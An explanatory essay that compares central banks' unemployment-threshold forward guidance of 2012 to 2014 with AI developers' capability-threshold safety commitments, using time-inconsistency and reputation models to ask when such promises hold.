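# Credibility of threshold-triggered commitments, from monetary policy to AI red lines

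## What central banks and AI developers promise when they set a threshold

A threshold commitment is a public promise whose terms depend on a stated condition. In the years after the 2008 financial crisis, central banks made several promises to keep interest rates near zero at least until unemployment or inflation reached a published number. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have made similar promises to add safeguards, or to stop work, once a model can do some specified dangerous thing. Both central banks and AI companies make these promises while the condition still looks distant and have to act after it is met, when keeping the promise may be expensive or may simply look like a mistake. The main difference between the two kinds of promise is what each party must do when the threshold is reached.

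### Interest rates at the floor

A central bank's policy rate is the short-term interest rate that it sets or steers directly, such as Bank Rate in the United Kingdom or the federal funds rate in the United States. A cut makes borrowing cheaper, and households and firms then tend to spend more. In a deep recession the bank may want to keep cutting after the rate reaches zero, but it can't cut much further because people can withdraw their deposits and hold cash, which pays zero interest. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Policy Perils of Low Interest Rates* (2018) explains that storing large amounts of cash is costly, so the floor is slightly below zero, at the rate where people start hoarding cash. Economists call this floor the effective lower bound. Danthine (2016), speaking when Switzerland and Denmark had rates of minus 0.75 percent, concluded that rates could go about "one inch" lower than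 economists had once thought, and probably not much further.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its policy rate to its floor in December 2008. The Bank of England cut Bank Rate to 0.5 percent in early 2009 and saw little room to go lower. Both then turned to forward guidance, a central bank's public statement about its future interest rates. These statements can affect borrowing now because the rate on a longer loan roughly follows the average of the short-term rates that lenders expect over its life. If lenders expect a policy rate of 0 percent this year and 2 percent next year, the rate on a two-year loan will be about 1 percent. If the central bank persuades them that the policy rate will stay at zero next year too, the loan's rate falls towards zero now, although the policy rate has not moved.

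When markets expect interest rates to rise sooner than the central bank does, the bank can use guidance simply to correct their forecast. It can also go further and promise to hold rates down for longer than it otherwise would, accepting higher inflation later in return for more activity now. In the theory summarised in the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), the boost depends on the gap between the rate path that markets had expected and the one the bank goes on to follow. The boost also depends on whether people believe the promise. *Forward guidance at the zero lower bound* (2014), from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, notes that a bank that makes this stronger promise will have an incentive to renege once conditions return to normal.

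Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2014, estimated in Brookings' *The new tools of monetary policy* (2020) that forward guidance and large-scale asset purchases together can stimulate the economy as much as interest rate cuts of about 3 percentage points. The estimate does not separate the effects of the two tools.

### Three kinds of forward guidance

The BIS article sorts guidance by how much the central bank specifies. Qualitative guidance gives no figure or date. In July 2013, for example, the European Central Bank said it would keep rates at or below their current level "for an extended period of time". Such wording leaves a bank almost free to set policy as it chooses and is easier for a divided committee to agree on, but the public learns little from it.

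Date-based guidance names a time. In *Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference*, Bernanke (2012) reported that the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee expected exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2015". A date is easy to understand, but the right date changes whenever the economy does, and the date alone doesn't show which news would change it or by how much. The Bank of England saw a risk to trust, because a bank that changes its date in response to events may seem to have gone back on its word.

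Threshold-based guidance names an economic condition rather than a date. The Federal Reserve (2012) announced that December that its near-zero rate would be appropriate at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, provided that projected inflation was no more than half a point above the 2 percent goal and longer-term inflation expectations held steady. Eight months later, the Bank of England said it intended not to raise Bank Rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Thresholds are attractive because expectations can adjust by themselves, which is what the US committee hoped for, according to the San Francisco Fed. After a bad jobs report, investors can work out that the first rate rise is further away without the central bank issuing a new date.

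The drawback of thresholds is complexity. Households have to know the unemployment rate and have some view of where it is heading. The statements are also longer. By the BIS article's count, the Federal Reserve used around 20 words for its qualitative guidance and about 100 for its thresholds, while the Bank of England used roughly 200.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

AI developers make comparable commitments in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish one, and twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards under the framework. METR's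 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds such thresholds alongside security for model weights (a trained model's learned numbers), restrictions on use, and conditions for halting deployment.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described them in general terms in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if necessary until the safeguards are ready.

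In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a model whose advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as the warning signs appear.

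The case for a conditional commitment is that people who disagree about the future can still agree to it. Those who think the dangerous capability is close expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never come expect to pay for little more than some tests. Carney (2013), writing as governor of the Bank of England to the finance minister, defended the unemployment threshold on similar grounds. Nobody knew how far British productivity would recover, but the committee could set the threshold without settling that question first. If productivity recovered strongly, unemployment would fall slowly and rates would stay low for longer; if it did not, unemployment would fall faster and rates would stay low for less time. A conditional commitment cannot remove the disagreement for good, since part of it returns as a dispute over whether the condition has been met.

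Developers who set a capability threshold generally expect to reach it, and they plan what they will do then. This makes it different from a red line, which is a limit on AI behaviour or use that nobody is ever meant to cross.

### The six parts of a threshold commitment

A threshold promise has six parts, whether or not all of them are written down: the variable, the level, the measurement, the decision that the variable has crossed the level, the response, and the rule for changing the promise. The table compares the Bank of England's 2013 guidance with the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

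| Part | UK unemployment threshold, 2013 | "High" biological and chemical threshold, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Unemployment | A model's help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Level | 7 percent | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Measurement | The headline rate in the Labour Force Survey | Automated tests with preset indicative scores, and deeper expert studies where needed |
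| Crossing determination | Follows from the published figure | Judgement by an internal Safety Advisory Group on all the evidence |
| Response | The committee reconsiders Bank Rate | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Rule for changing it | Three conditions that end the guidance early | Periodic review; safeguards may change if a rival deploys without comparable ones |

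The Bank chose unemployment as its variable partly because the figures were reliable. Growth in national output is a more familiar measure of recovery, but statisticians revise it heavily. Since 1993, first estimates had shown annual growth climbing above 3 percent on four occasions, and later revisions erased two of those within six months. A threshold based on output growth might therefore have appeared to be met until revised data showed that it had not been. Unemployment figures seldom change much after publication, and an official statistics agency compiles them, so the Bank had almost no say in whether its condition was met.

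An AI developer measures its own model, and it cannot measure the variable directly. The ideal test of Karnofsky's example would have novices try to build a real weapon, so developers use proxies, such as questions about laboratory troubleshooting. A model may score well on a proxy because it memorised the answers, or poorly because the testers did not draw out what it could do. Because testers may miss abilities, OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Given this uncertainty, people with discretion must make a crossing determination (fourth row of the table), which is a formal decision that the model has met the threshold. Some developers also add an early-warning level below the threshold so that they act before the model reaches it.

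The last row includes escape clauses, which set out when the promiser may depart from the promise. The Bank of England called its own "knockouts". The guidance would lapse if the rate-setting committee thought inflation more likely than not to be at least 2.5 percent 18 to 24 months ahead, if medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored, or if the Bank's financial stability committee found that low rates posed a threat it could not contain by other means. All three concern the Bank's own economy and mandate, whereas the clauses in AI frameworks more often concern competitors. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, so long as the change does not meaningfully add to overall risk, the company announces it, and its safeguards remain stricter than the other developer's. The clause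 is based on marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already pose.

### Thresholds and triggers

The Bank of England used "threshold" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean a level before which it would not act and after which it could choose whether to. A trigger is a level at which the promiser must act. The Bank's 7 percent unemployment level was a threshold, which Carney's letter described as merely a "way station". Had it been a trigger, the Bank would have had to start raising rates as soon as unemployment reached it, whatever else was happening. The Bank rejected triggers for all its conditions because it thought no single indicator sums up an economy well enough, and it accepted that guidance with a less definite end point might have less effect.

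The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for December 2012 record that a few participants worried the public would mistake the thresholds for triggers of an immediate interest rate rise. Others thought the chairman could clear this up at press conferences.

Capability thresholds, despite the name, mostly work as triggers. At OpenAI's High level, the company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At its Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. Meta's framework is blunter, ruling out release at one level and further development at the next. The comparison by Bengio and colleagues includes exceptions. At one of NVIDIA's upper levels, for instance, the framework requires a detailed risk assessment and a business leader's approval, which is closer to the Bank of England's promise to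 reconsider.

The Bank could break its promise only by tightening policy too early, while unemployment was above 7 percent and no knockout applied. Once unemployment reached 7 percent, it could raise rates, hold them or cut them without breaking its word. A developer under a trigger, by contrast, is bound only once the level is reached, and it breaks its promise by then carrying on as before. Keeping the promise may mean holding back a finished product while competitors sell theirs, or interrupting work already under way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes such an interruption. When OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements.

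A promiser who wants to escape a threshold gains from an early finding that the variable has reached the level, while one who wants to escape a trigger gains from a late finding or none. Central banks had little opportunity to influence the finding because others published the number. AI developers have more, because they run many of the tests themselves and the level is usually a phrase such as "meaningful" help. A central bank's success in honouring an unemployment threshold is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer will honour a trigger. A closer comparison would be a central bank's promise to take costly action at a stated level, such as buying foreign currency without limit whenever the exchange rate touched a floor.

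### Kept, reinterpreted, replaced or abandoned

Few threshold commitments are openly defied, so sorting them into four outcomes captures much more of what happens to them than sorting them into kept and broken.

- Kept: the promiser does what the original words require, on the original measure. Using an escape clause counts as keeping the promise if the stated conditions for it hold.
- Reinterpreted: the words stay in place, but the promiser reads them in a way that changes what they require, for example by deciding that a test no longer measures the capability in question.
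- Replaced: the promiser withdraws the terms and publishes others that serve the same purpose.
- Abandoned: the promiser drops the promise, or lets the level pass without the required response, and puts nothing in its place.

An institution can replace a commitment without weakening it. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced its mid-2015 date with unemployment and inflation thresholds, and stated that it regarded the two as consistent. But an amendment may break the original promise even if the institution reserved the right to amend. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. If it does, that will be a replacement, and one has to compare the old and new terms to see whether the new ones require less. Timing also matters, because a developer has less to gain from rewriting a level years before reaching it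 than from doing so when a model is waiting for release.

A promise based on a threshold in the narrow sense is fairly easy to keep, because the promiser only has to wait. To keep a promise based on a trigger, someone has to establish that the line was crossed and then accept the downsides of acting on it.

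## Why a promise can be broken when it falls due

A promise based on a trigger falls due when the promiser has a lot to lose by keeping it and already has most of the benefits of having made it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the best plan to announce today is not the best one to carry out later. In the classic treatment, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can face the problem even if it wants only what its citizens want and knows exactly what its policies will do.

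One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society is best off if nobody builds there, but once houses are standing, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will build no levees. People who believed this would stay away. But they can work out that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Similarly, the prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it.

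The general argument needs only two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, g₁ and g₂ the government's policies, and S the welfare of society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on g₂ as well as on g₁. By the second period x₁ is in the past, and the government sets g₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) + ∂S/∂g₂ = 0.

A government that could fix the whole plan at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

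(∂x₁/∂g₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, and through that behaviour on welfare. The two plans agree only when it is zero. On the flood plain it is large, because people build houses there in the expectation of levees. A government that picks the best action in every period has no reason to count the effect of today's policy on decisions people made yesterday, so it can do worse than one bound to a rule. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this can happen even when the government is not short-sighted and weighs the whole future correctly.

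A central bank that has promised to keep rates low for longer is tempted to break the promise after the recovery because the households and firms that relied on it have already done their spending. An AI developer that promises to pause at some capability may gain customers, staff and the patience of regulators for years before a model reaches it. When one does, the developer already has those benefits, while the losses from pausing are still to come.

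### What a surprise is worth

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned the problem into a small model of inflation that makes it possible to calculate when a promise will hold. In each period the central bank wants to minimise a cost

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and lent money. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of inflation that people did not expect. Surprise inflation can lower unemployment for a while, and it reduces the real value of what the government owes. The American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so one extra point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

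Take a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in percent. If the bank chooses afresh each year, it treats expectations as given and picks π = b/a, which is 4 percent. People can work this out, so they expect 4 percent, there is no surprise, and the cost is 8. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the cost would be zero. But if people expect zero and the bank then chooses 4 percent, the cost is 8 − 16 = −8, which is 8 lower than if the bank had kept its word. Barro and Gordon call this difference the temptation, and in general it equals b²/2a.

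The bank can't collect the gain regularly, because people learn to expect the inflation. Inflation is then 4 percent every year, with no benefit. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues build the same weakness into a standard modern model in which firms adjust their prices only slowly. They find that welfare is much lower than under a bank that sticks to an inflation target.

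### When reputation is enough

No law or contract enforces the promise in this model, but people are less likely to believe a bank that has broken its word. Barro and Gordon assume that after a breach people expect the discretionary 4 percent for one year and then trust the bank again. In the example, the year of distrust causes a loss of 8. The bank multiplies this future loss by a discount factor q, the value today of one unit next year. If q is 0.9, the loss is worth 7.2 today, which is less than the temptation of 8. The bank would therefore cheat, and because people know this, they never believe its promise of zero inflation.

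They would believe a weaker promise. A higher promised rate leaves less to gain from a surprise, and the lowest rate that the bank can credibly announce is

π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

This is about 0.2 percent when q is 0.9 and 1.3 percent when q is 0.5. As q falls towards zero, it approaches 4 percent, the same as with no promise.

The threat of longer distrust makes stronger promises credible. If people withheld their trust for two years after a breach, the bank would lose 8 × (0.9 + 0.81), or 13.7, and the promise of zero inflation would hold. The model does not determine how long distrust will last, which Barro and Gordon regarded as an unsolved difficulty. In the model, the longest punishment is always best because nobody ever has to carry it out. But if luck also affects inflation and the public cannot tell bad luck from cheating, people will sometimes punish an honest bank, and permanent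 distrust is probably too harsh.

The reasoning applies to promises of any kind. Let G be the one-time gain from a breach, L the yearly value of being trusted, and n the number of years for which distrust lasts. The promiser keeps its word if

G ≤ L(q + q² + … + qⁿ).

If trust never returns, the sum in brackets is q/(1 − q), which is 9 when q is 0.9 and 1 when q is 0.5. A patient promiser (q = 0.9) would therefore turn down a breach whose gain equalled the value of five years of trust, and an impatient one (q = 0.5) would accept it.

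The condition also fails when everyone knows which year of the relationship will be the last. In that year there is no later trust to lose, so the promiser breaks its word. People foresee this and expect nothing from the last year whatever happens before it, so a breach in the year before loses no trust either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so no promise holds in any year. An uncertain end has a milder effect, similar to heavier discounting. If the relationship has a one-in-three chance of ending each year, a q of 0.9 becomes 0.6 and the sum falls from 9 to 1.5. Barro and Gordon mention another family of models, in which the public is unsure what the policymaker wants and learns from its conduct. In those models, promises can hold even when the last date is known.

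The gain from a breach also varies over time. In the inflation model, b is high in recessions and wars, when a government badly needs jobs or revenue, and q is probably low in wars as well. A promise can therefore hold for years and then fail in an emergency, even if the character of the people who made it has not changed. A long record of keeping a promise when there was little to gain from breaking it is thus weak evidence about what will happen when the gain is large.

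### Escape clauses that cost something

Some emergencies justify breaking a promise, and a promiser who could never do so might cause more harm than one who had made no promise. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, give wars, commodity-price shocks, financial panics and "horizon-expanding inventions" as examples of events too rare for anyone to write a sensible rule about in advance. They proposed that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and face a fixed penalty whenever it overrides the rule. If society sets the penalty well, the bank will override the rule only after a large shock.

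The inflation model shows why this can work. Suppose a is still 1, but b is 2 in nine years out of ten and 6 in the tenth, a crisis year, and people form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be. The gain from overriding a promise of zero inflation is b²/2a, or 2 in an ordinary year and 18 in a crisis. If the bank's private penalty for invoking the escape clause is between 2 and 18, it will keep the promise in ordinary years and invoke the clause in crises. The table compares the results. Average cost is the mean of z over the years, excluding the private penalty, and a negative number is better than zero.

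| Arrangement | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a crisis year | Inflation people expect | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise with no escape clause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise with a costly escape clause | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.36 |
| No promise | 2 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.16 |

If the clause is free to invoke, the bank gains by invoking it in ordinary years too. People expect this, so a free escape clause is equivalent to full discretion (the bottom row of the table), however strict the rest of the promise sounds. Setting the cost above 18 is the opposite error, because it makes the promise rigid. A costly clause is not always worth having either. If a crisis raised b only to 3, the average cost with the clause would be 0.18, slightly worse than with a rigid promise. Flood and Isard reach the same conclusion in their own model, where a rigid rule is better if shocks are mild or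 the underlying temptation is strong. They also warn that their argument does not support announcing a rule and then not taking it seriously, which they thought had sometimes happened.

Susanne Lohmann published a related model in 1992 and summarised it in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003). In the model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can still override or dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. After a small shock, the penalty outweighs the government's gain from an override, so the banker sets policy freely. After a large shock, the banker gives way just enough to make an override not worthwhile. The government therefore never uses its power, but the banker still relaxes the promise of low inflation in extreme conditions.

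Governments create these institutions and can abolish them, so the penalty for breaking a promise needs another source. Lohmann's answer is an audience that notices departures and punishes them, such as voters who turn a government out or unions that demand higher wages. Voters can impose a very large penalty, but they follow few details and tend to punish a justified departure as harshly as an unjustified one. Specialists can tell the two apart and excuse the first, but there are too few of them to do much damage. Germany's Bundesbank regularly missed its yearly targets for the money supply, explained why to an audience of economists, banks and wage negotiators, and kept its reputation. It still could not use this escape clause at will, because it did not decide by itself whether the excuse was good enough. Capability thresholds probably resemble those money-supply targets more than a fixed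 exchange rate, because few voters could describe a capability threshold.

Even the right penalty for breaking a promise may not be enough to make the promise credible. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) studies governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but can devalue if they accept a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. Higher wages mean more unemployment if the government holds the rate, which makes it more willing to devalue, so the expectation can cause the devaluation. In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the penalty is set at the level that should produce the best outcome, in which the government devalues 13.5 percent of the time. The same penalty also permits an outcome in which it devalues 44.6 percent of the time, and society is then worse off than under a rate that could never change. Doubts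 about whether an AI developer will pause could similarly make a pause less likely, if rivals who expect it to continue speed up and so increase what it would lose by pausing.

Obstfeld adds that the cost has to fall on the policymaker personally. A cost spread across society will deter some devaluations but will not generally lead the policymaker to devalue in the right cases.

### Certainty against flexibility

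The models so far assume that a promise has been made. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, ask when a government would make one. A government that does not commit this year can still do so next year, but in their first model it cannot undo a commitment, so there is value in waiting. In their numerical example, a government that had to choose permanently between a simple rule and discretion would always choose the rule. When it is free to wait, it puts off committing in 30 percent of years, when the economy has just had a large shock. Raising the variance of the shocks by a tenth increases that share to about 35 percent. The same reasoning makes a government slow to drop a rule it already has. If this reasoning carries over to AI, developers will be most reluctant to bind themselves when they are least sure what is coming.

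In *Providing Certainty*, a poster for a 2026 economics conference, Choi, Schlom and Zhu look at the people a promise is meant to influence. In their simplest example, a government wants a firm to invest now and promises a subsidy for next year, which may turn out cheap or expensive to provide. Suppose the investment costs the firm 10 and earns it 2 a year for two years, the two cases are equally likely, and each unit of subsidy costs the government 1 in the cheap case and 2 in the expensive one. If the government could make the subsidy conditional on the firm investing now, it would pay 12 in the cheap case and nothing in the expensive one, at an expected cost of 6.

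The government usually cannot impose that condition, and then the firm does better to wait and see which case arises. To get the investment now, the government has to promise something even in the case where it will regret the promise. The cheapest promise that works is 8 in the cheap case and 4 in the expensive one. Its expected cost is 8, including the extra 2 the government pays for certainty. A promise that lapses whenever it becomes expensive costs less, but it does not persuade people who have to act before they know whether it will lapse. The model assumes that the government will pay what it promised, so the result concerns how much flexibility to give up, not how to make the promise binding.

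### A pause in invented numbers

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that has promised to pause work if a model reaches a stated capability. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a model reaches that capability, and pausing would cost $400 million in lost sales and idle staff. If the developer carries on instead, there is a 50 percent chance that outsiders find out. If they do, the developer would pay a legal penalty of $100 million and lose $300 million a year for three years, because customers, recruits and officials would trust it less. With q at 0.9, those three years of losses are worth $732 million today.

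The developer pauses if

C ≤ d(F + T),

where C is the cost of the pause, d the chance of discovery, F the legal penalty and T the present value of the lost trust. The right-hand side is 0.5 × (100 + 732), or $416 million, so the developer pauses, though only just. The $416 million plays the same part as the cost of invoking an escape clause. The developer will accept any pause that is cheaper than this and refuse any that is dearer. If the chance of discovery fell below 48 percent, it would carry on.

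Now suppose the developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this model will decide the race, putting whichever company has it first so far ahead that customers and officials will have to deal with that company whether they trust it or not. Lost trust then matters only in the other 20 percent of cases, and its value falls from $732 million to $146 million. The expected cost of a breach drops to $123 million, so the developer carries on. Because the original margin was thin, even a 5 percent chance of a decisive lead would have changed the decision. This is the last-period problem again, since the developer expects that the years in which it would have been punished will not matter.

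A race also makes pausing more expensive. If winning is worth $20 billion and pausing lowers the chance of winning by ten percentage points, the pause costs another $2 billion.

| Case | Cost of pausing ($ million) | Expected cost of a breach ($ million) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400 | 416 | Pauses |
| Chance of discovery falls to 30 percent | 400 | 250 | Carries on |
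| 80 percent chance that the model decides the race | 400 | 123 | Carries on |
| The same, with a legal penalty of $700 million | 400 | 423 | Pauses |
| The same, with that penalty and a $20 billion prize | 2,400 | 423 | Carries on |

When reputation matters little, the legal penalty has to provide most of the deterrence. In the third row, it would have to rise from $100 million to about $654 million before the developer paused, or to $254 million if discovery were certain. With the $20 billion prize and a 50 percent chance of discovery, it would have to be about $4.7 billion. These figures assume that someone can still collect the penalty from the winner. If a decisive lead would put the developer beyond the reach of regulators, the developer would give less weight to the penalty as well as to the lost trust.

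The comparison with central banks is loose in two respects. First, a central bank sets interest rates several times a year and expects to do so for decades, so a breach can hurt it on many later occasions, whereas a developer may reach a particular capability threshold only once. Second, in the inflation model the bank gains nothing on average from a breach that everybody foresaw, so public scepticism removes much of its reason to cheat. A developer can profit from releasing a model even if nobody ever believed the developer would hold back, so scepticism leaves most of its incentive in place.

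The example also leaves out any wish the developer has to avoid harm. If it valued the harm a pause would prevent at $300 million, the net cost of pausing in the third row would fall to $100 million, and it would pause. But the same wish can also lead a developer not to pause, if it sincerely believes that pausing would let a less careful rival win and so add to the harm. Some developers write clauses about competitors for that reason. As with the levees, the promiser can mean well both when it makes the promise and when it breaks it.

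## The unemployment thresholds of the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, 2012 to 2014

Unemployment fell to the thresholds set by the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England much earlier than the banks had forecast, at a time when neither wanted higher interest rates. This was almost the opposite of the problem described in the theory of time inconsistency, in which a central bank that has promised low rates later wants to raise them too soon. Both banks kept rates near zero long after unemployment reached the thresholds, and stopped using an unemployment figure in their guidance. Critics accused them of giving guidance that they then could not stick to.

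### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent

When the Federal Reserve adopted its threshold on 12 December 2012, the latest unemployment rate was 7.7 percent. In its new forecast, the Fed expected unemployment to fall below 6.5 percent in about three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Which Fed Guidance Should We Believe?* gives the expected date as mid-2015. The guidance that the threshold replaced had used the same date, which is why the committee could describe the threshold as consistent with it.

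The wording left the committee considerable discretion. The committee said it "currently anticipates" that a near-zero rate would be appropriate at least while unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent and the two inflation conditions held. In deciding how long to keep policy easy, the Federal Reserve would also consider other labour market measures, signs of inflation pressure and financial developments. One member, Jeffrey Lacker, voted against the statement because he objected to the Federal Reserve's asset purchases and to how the statement described the conditions for low rates.

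Bernanke told reporters the same day that 6.5 percent was a level at which the committee would consider raising rates (The Washington Times, 2012). He repeated the point in March 2013, and the *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* has the phrase "thresholds, not triggers". In the projections that the Federal Reserve published with the new guidance, 14 of the 19 policymakers expected the policy rate to be at its floor at the end of 2014, but only one expected it to be there at the end of 2015.

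Unemployment had fallen to 7.0 percent by November 2013. On 18 December the committee kept the 6.5 percent figure and added that it would probably hold rates near zero "well past the time" that unemployment fell below it, especially if projected inflation stayed under 2 percent. Bernanke said the committee had "clarified its guidance", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* (2013). The Federal Reserve later explained that the committee had wanted to say more about policy after unemployment crossed the threshold, which the 2012 wording had left open. But anyone who had thought rates would probably first rise when unemployment reached 6.5 percent now had to expect a much later rise.

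Janet Yellen took over as chair in February 2014 and told lawmakers that month that the unemployment rate alone was not an adequate gauge of the economy's health. Yellen said there was still "a great deal of slack" in the labour market, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Changes Interest Rate Policy Linking to Wider Data Range* (2014). Slack means people and equipment that an economy could put to work without pushing up inflation.

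On 19 March, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the committee removed the unemployment threshold from its guidance. It would instead use a wide range of information to assess progress, "both realized and expected", towards maximum employment and 2 percent inflation. It expected to keep the rate near zero for a considerable time after its asset purchases ended. It added that the economy might need rates below their normal level for a while even once employment and inflation were close to their goals. It said the new guidance did not signal any change in its policy intentions.

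According to the minutes, reproduced in Fox Business' *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*, all the voting members thought the thresholds should be replaced at that meeting because unemployment was likely to fall below 6.5 percent soon. Almost all wanted qualitative language in their place. A couple preferred to add a promise of low rates if projected inflation stayed persistently below 2 percent.

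Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the new guidance. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he argued that the guidance weakened the credibility of the 2 percent inflation target and created uncertainty about policy. Inflation was below target at the time, so he was objecting that the committee had become too vague about its determination to bring inflation back up. He did support the passage about keeping rates below normal even after the economy had recovered.

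The unemployment rate for April 2014 was 6.3 percent. The Federal Reserve first raised its rate 20 months later, on 16 December 2015, when unemployment was 5.0 percent. Three years earlier, 18 of the 19 policymakers had expected a rise by the end of 2015, so their projections were about right on the date but wrong about how far unemployment would have fallen by then. The "mid-2015" guidance that the committee dropped in 2012 predicted the first rise better than the threshold did. That was partly luck, because unemployment fell faster than expected, which made an earlier rise more likely, while unexpectedly low inflation made a later one more likely.

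### The Bank of England's 7 percent

The Bank of England chose a threshold of 7 percent, between the actual unemployment rate (7.8 percent in the three months to May 2013) and the medium-term equilibrium rate, which Bank staff put at around 6.5 percent, though with considerable uncertainty. The equilibrium rate is roughly where unemployment would settle once temporary shocks had passed, and wages and prices tend to rise faster if unemployment stays below it. The Bank thought it would have to start withdrawing stimulus before unemployment fell to that rate, so it wanted to reconsider its policy somewhat earlier.

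The Bank of England did not expect unemployment to fall to its 7 percent threshold soon. Carney told the finance minister that, if Bank Rate stayed at 0.5 percent, unemployment was as likely to reach 7 percent after the third quarter of 2016 as before it. A fall to 7 percent would require more than 250,000 extra jobs even if the labour force did not grow, and well over 750,000 if it grew as the Bank expected over three years.

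UK unemployment fell faster than forecasters expected, from 7.6 percent in the three months to September 2013 to 7.4 percent in the three months to October and 7.1 percent in the three months to November. In November the committee saw a two-in-five chance of reaching the 7 percent threshold by the last quarter of 2014, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics*. In December the OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, did not expect the rate to reach 7 percent until the second quarter of 2015, according to its *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013).

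In February 2014, with unemployment close to the threshold, the Bank of England published guidance for the period after the threshold was reached. Its *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) estimated that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1 to 1.5 percent of annual output. About half of this was the gap between unemployment of 7.1 percent and an equilibrium rate that the Bank now put at 6 to 6.5 percent. The rest came mostly from people with jobs who wanted longer hours. The committee aimed to use up this slack over the next two to three years while keeping inflation close to the 2 percent target. It judged that it could use up more of the slack before raising Bank Rate, and it expected any rises to be gradual and to leave the rate well below its average of 5 percent before the financial crisis.

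The new guidance set no figure that had to be met before interest rates could rise. The August 2013 guidance remained in force for the time being, and at its monthly meetings the committee continued to check the three knockouts and found that none applied. Unemployment edged up to 7.2 percent in the last quarter of 2013, then fell to 6.9 percent in the three months to February 2014. At that point, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014), the August 2013 guidance "ceased to apply" and the February guidance took over.

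Bank Rate stayed at 0.5 percent until August 2016, when the Bank cut it to 0.25 percent after the vote to leave the European Union. The first rise, on 2 November 2017, only reversed that cut. Bank Rate did not go above 0.5 percent, the level named in the 2013 promise, until August 2018. The Bank had once expected to start tightening before unemployment fell to its equilibrium rate. By November 2017 unemployment was about 4.3 percent, more than two points below that rate.

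| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | December 2012 | August 2013 |
| Latest unemployment rate at that time | 7.7 percent | 7.8 percent |
| Threshold | 6.5 percent | 7 percent |
| When the bank expected to reach it | About mid-2015 | As likely after September 2016 as before |
| When unemployment first passed it | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 |
| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 |
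| Unemployment at the first rise | 5.0 percent | About 4.3 percent |

### Why unemployment fell faster than the forecasts

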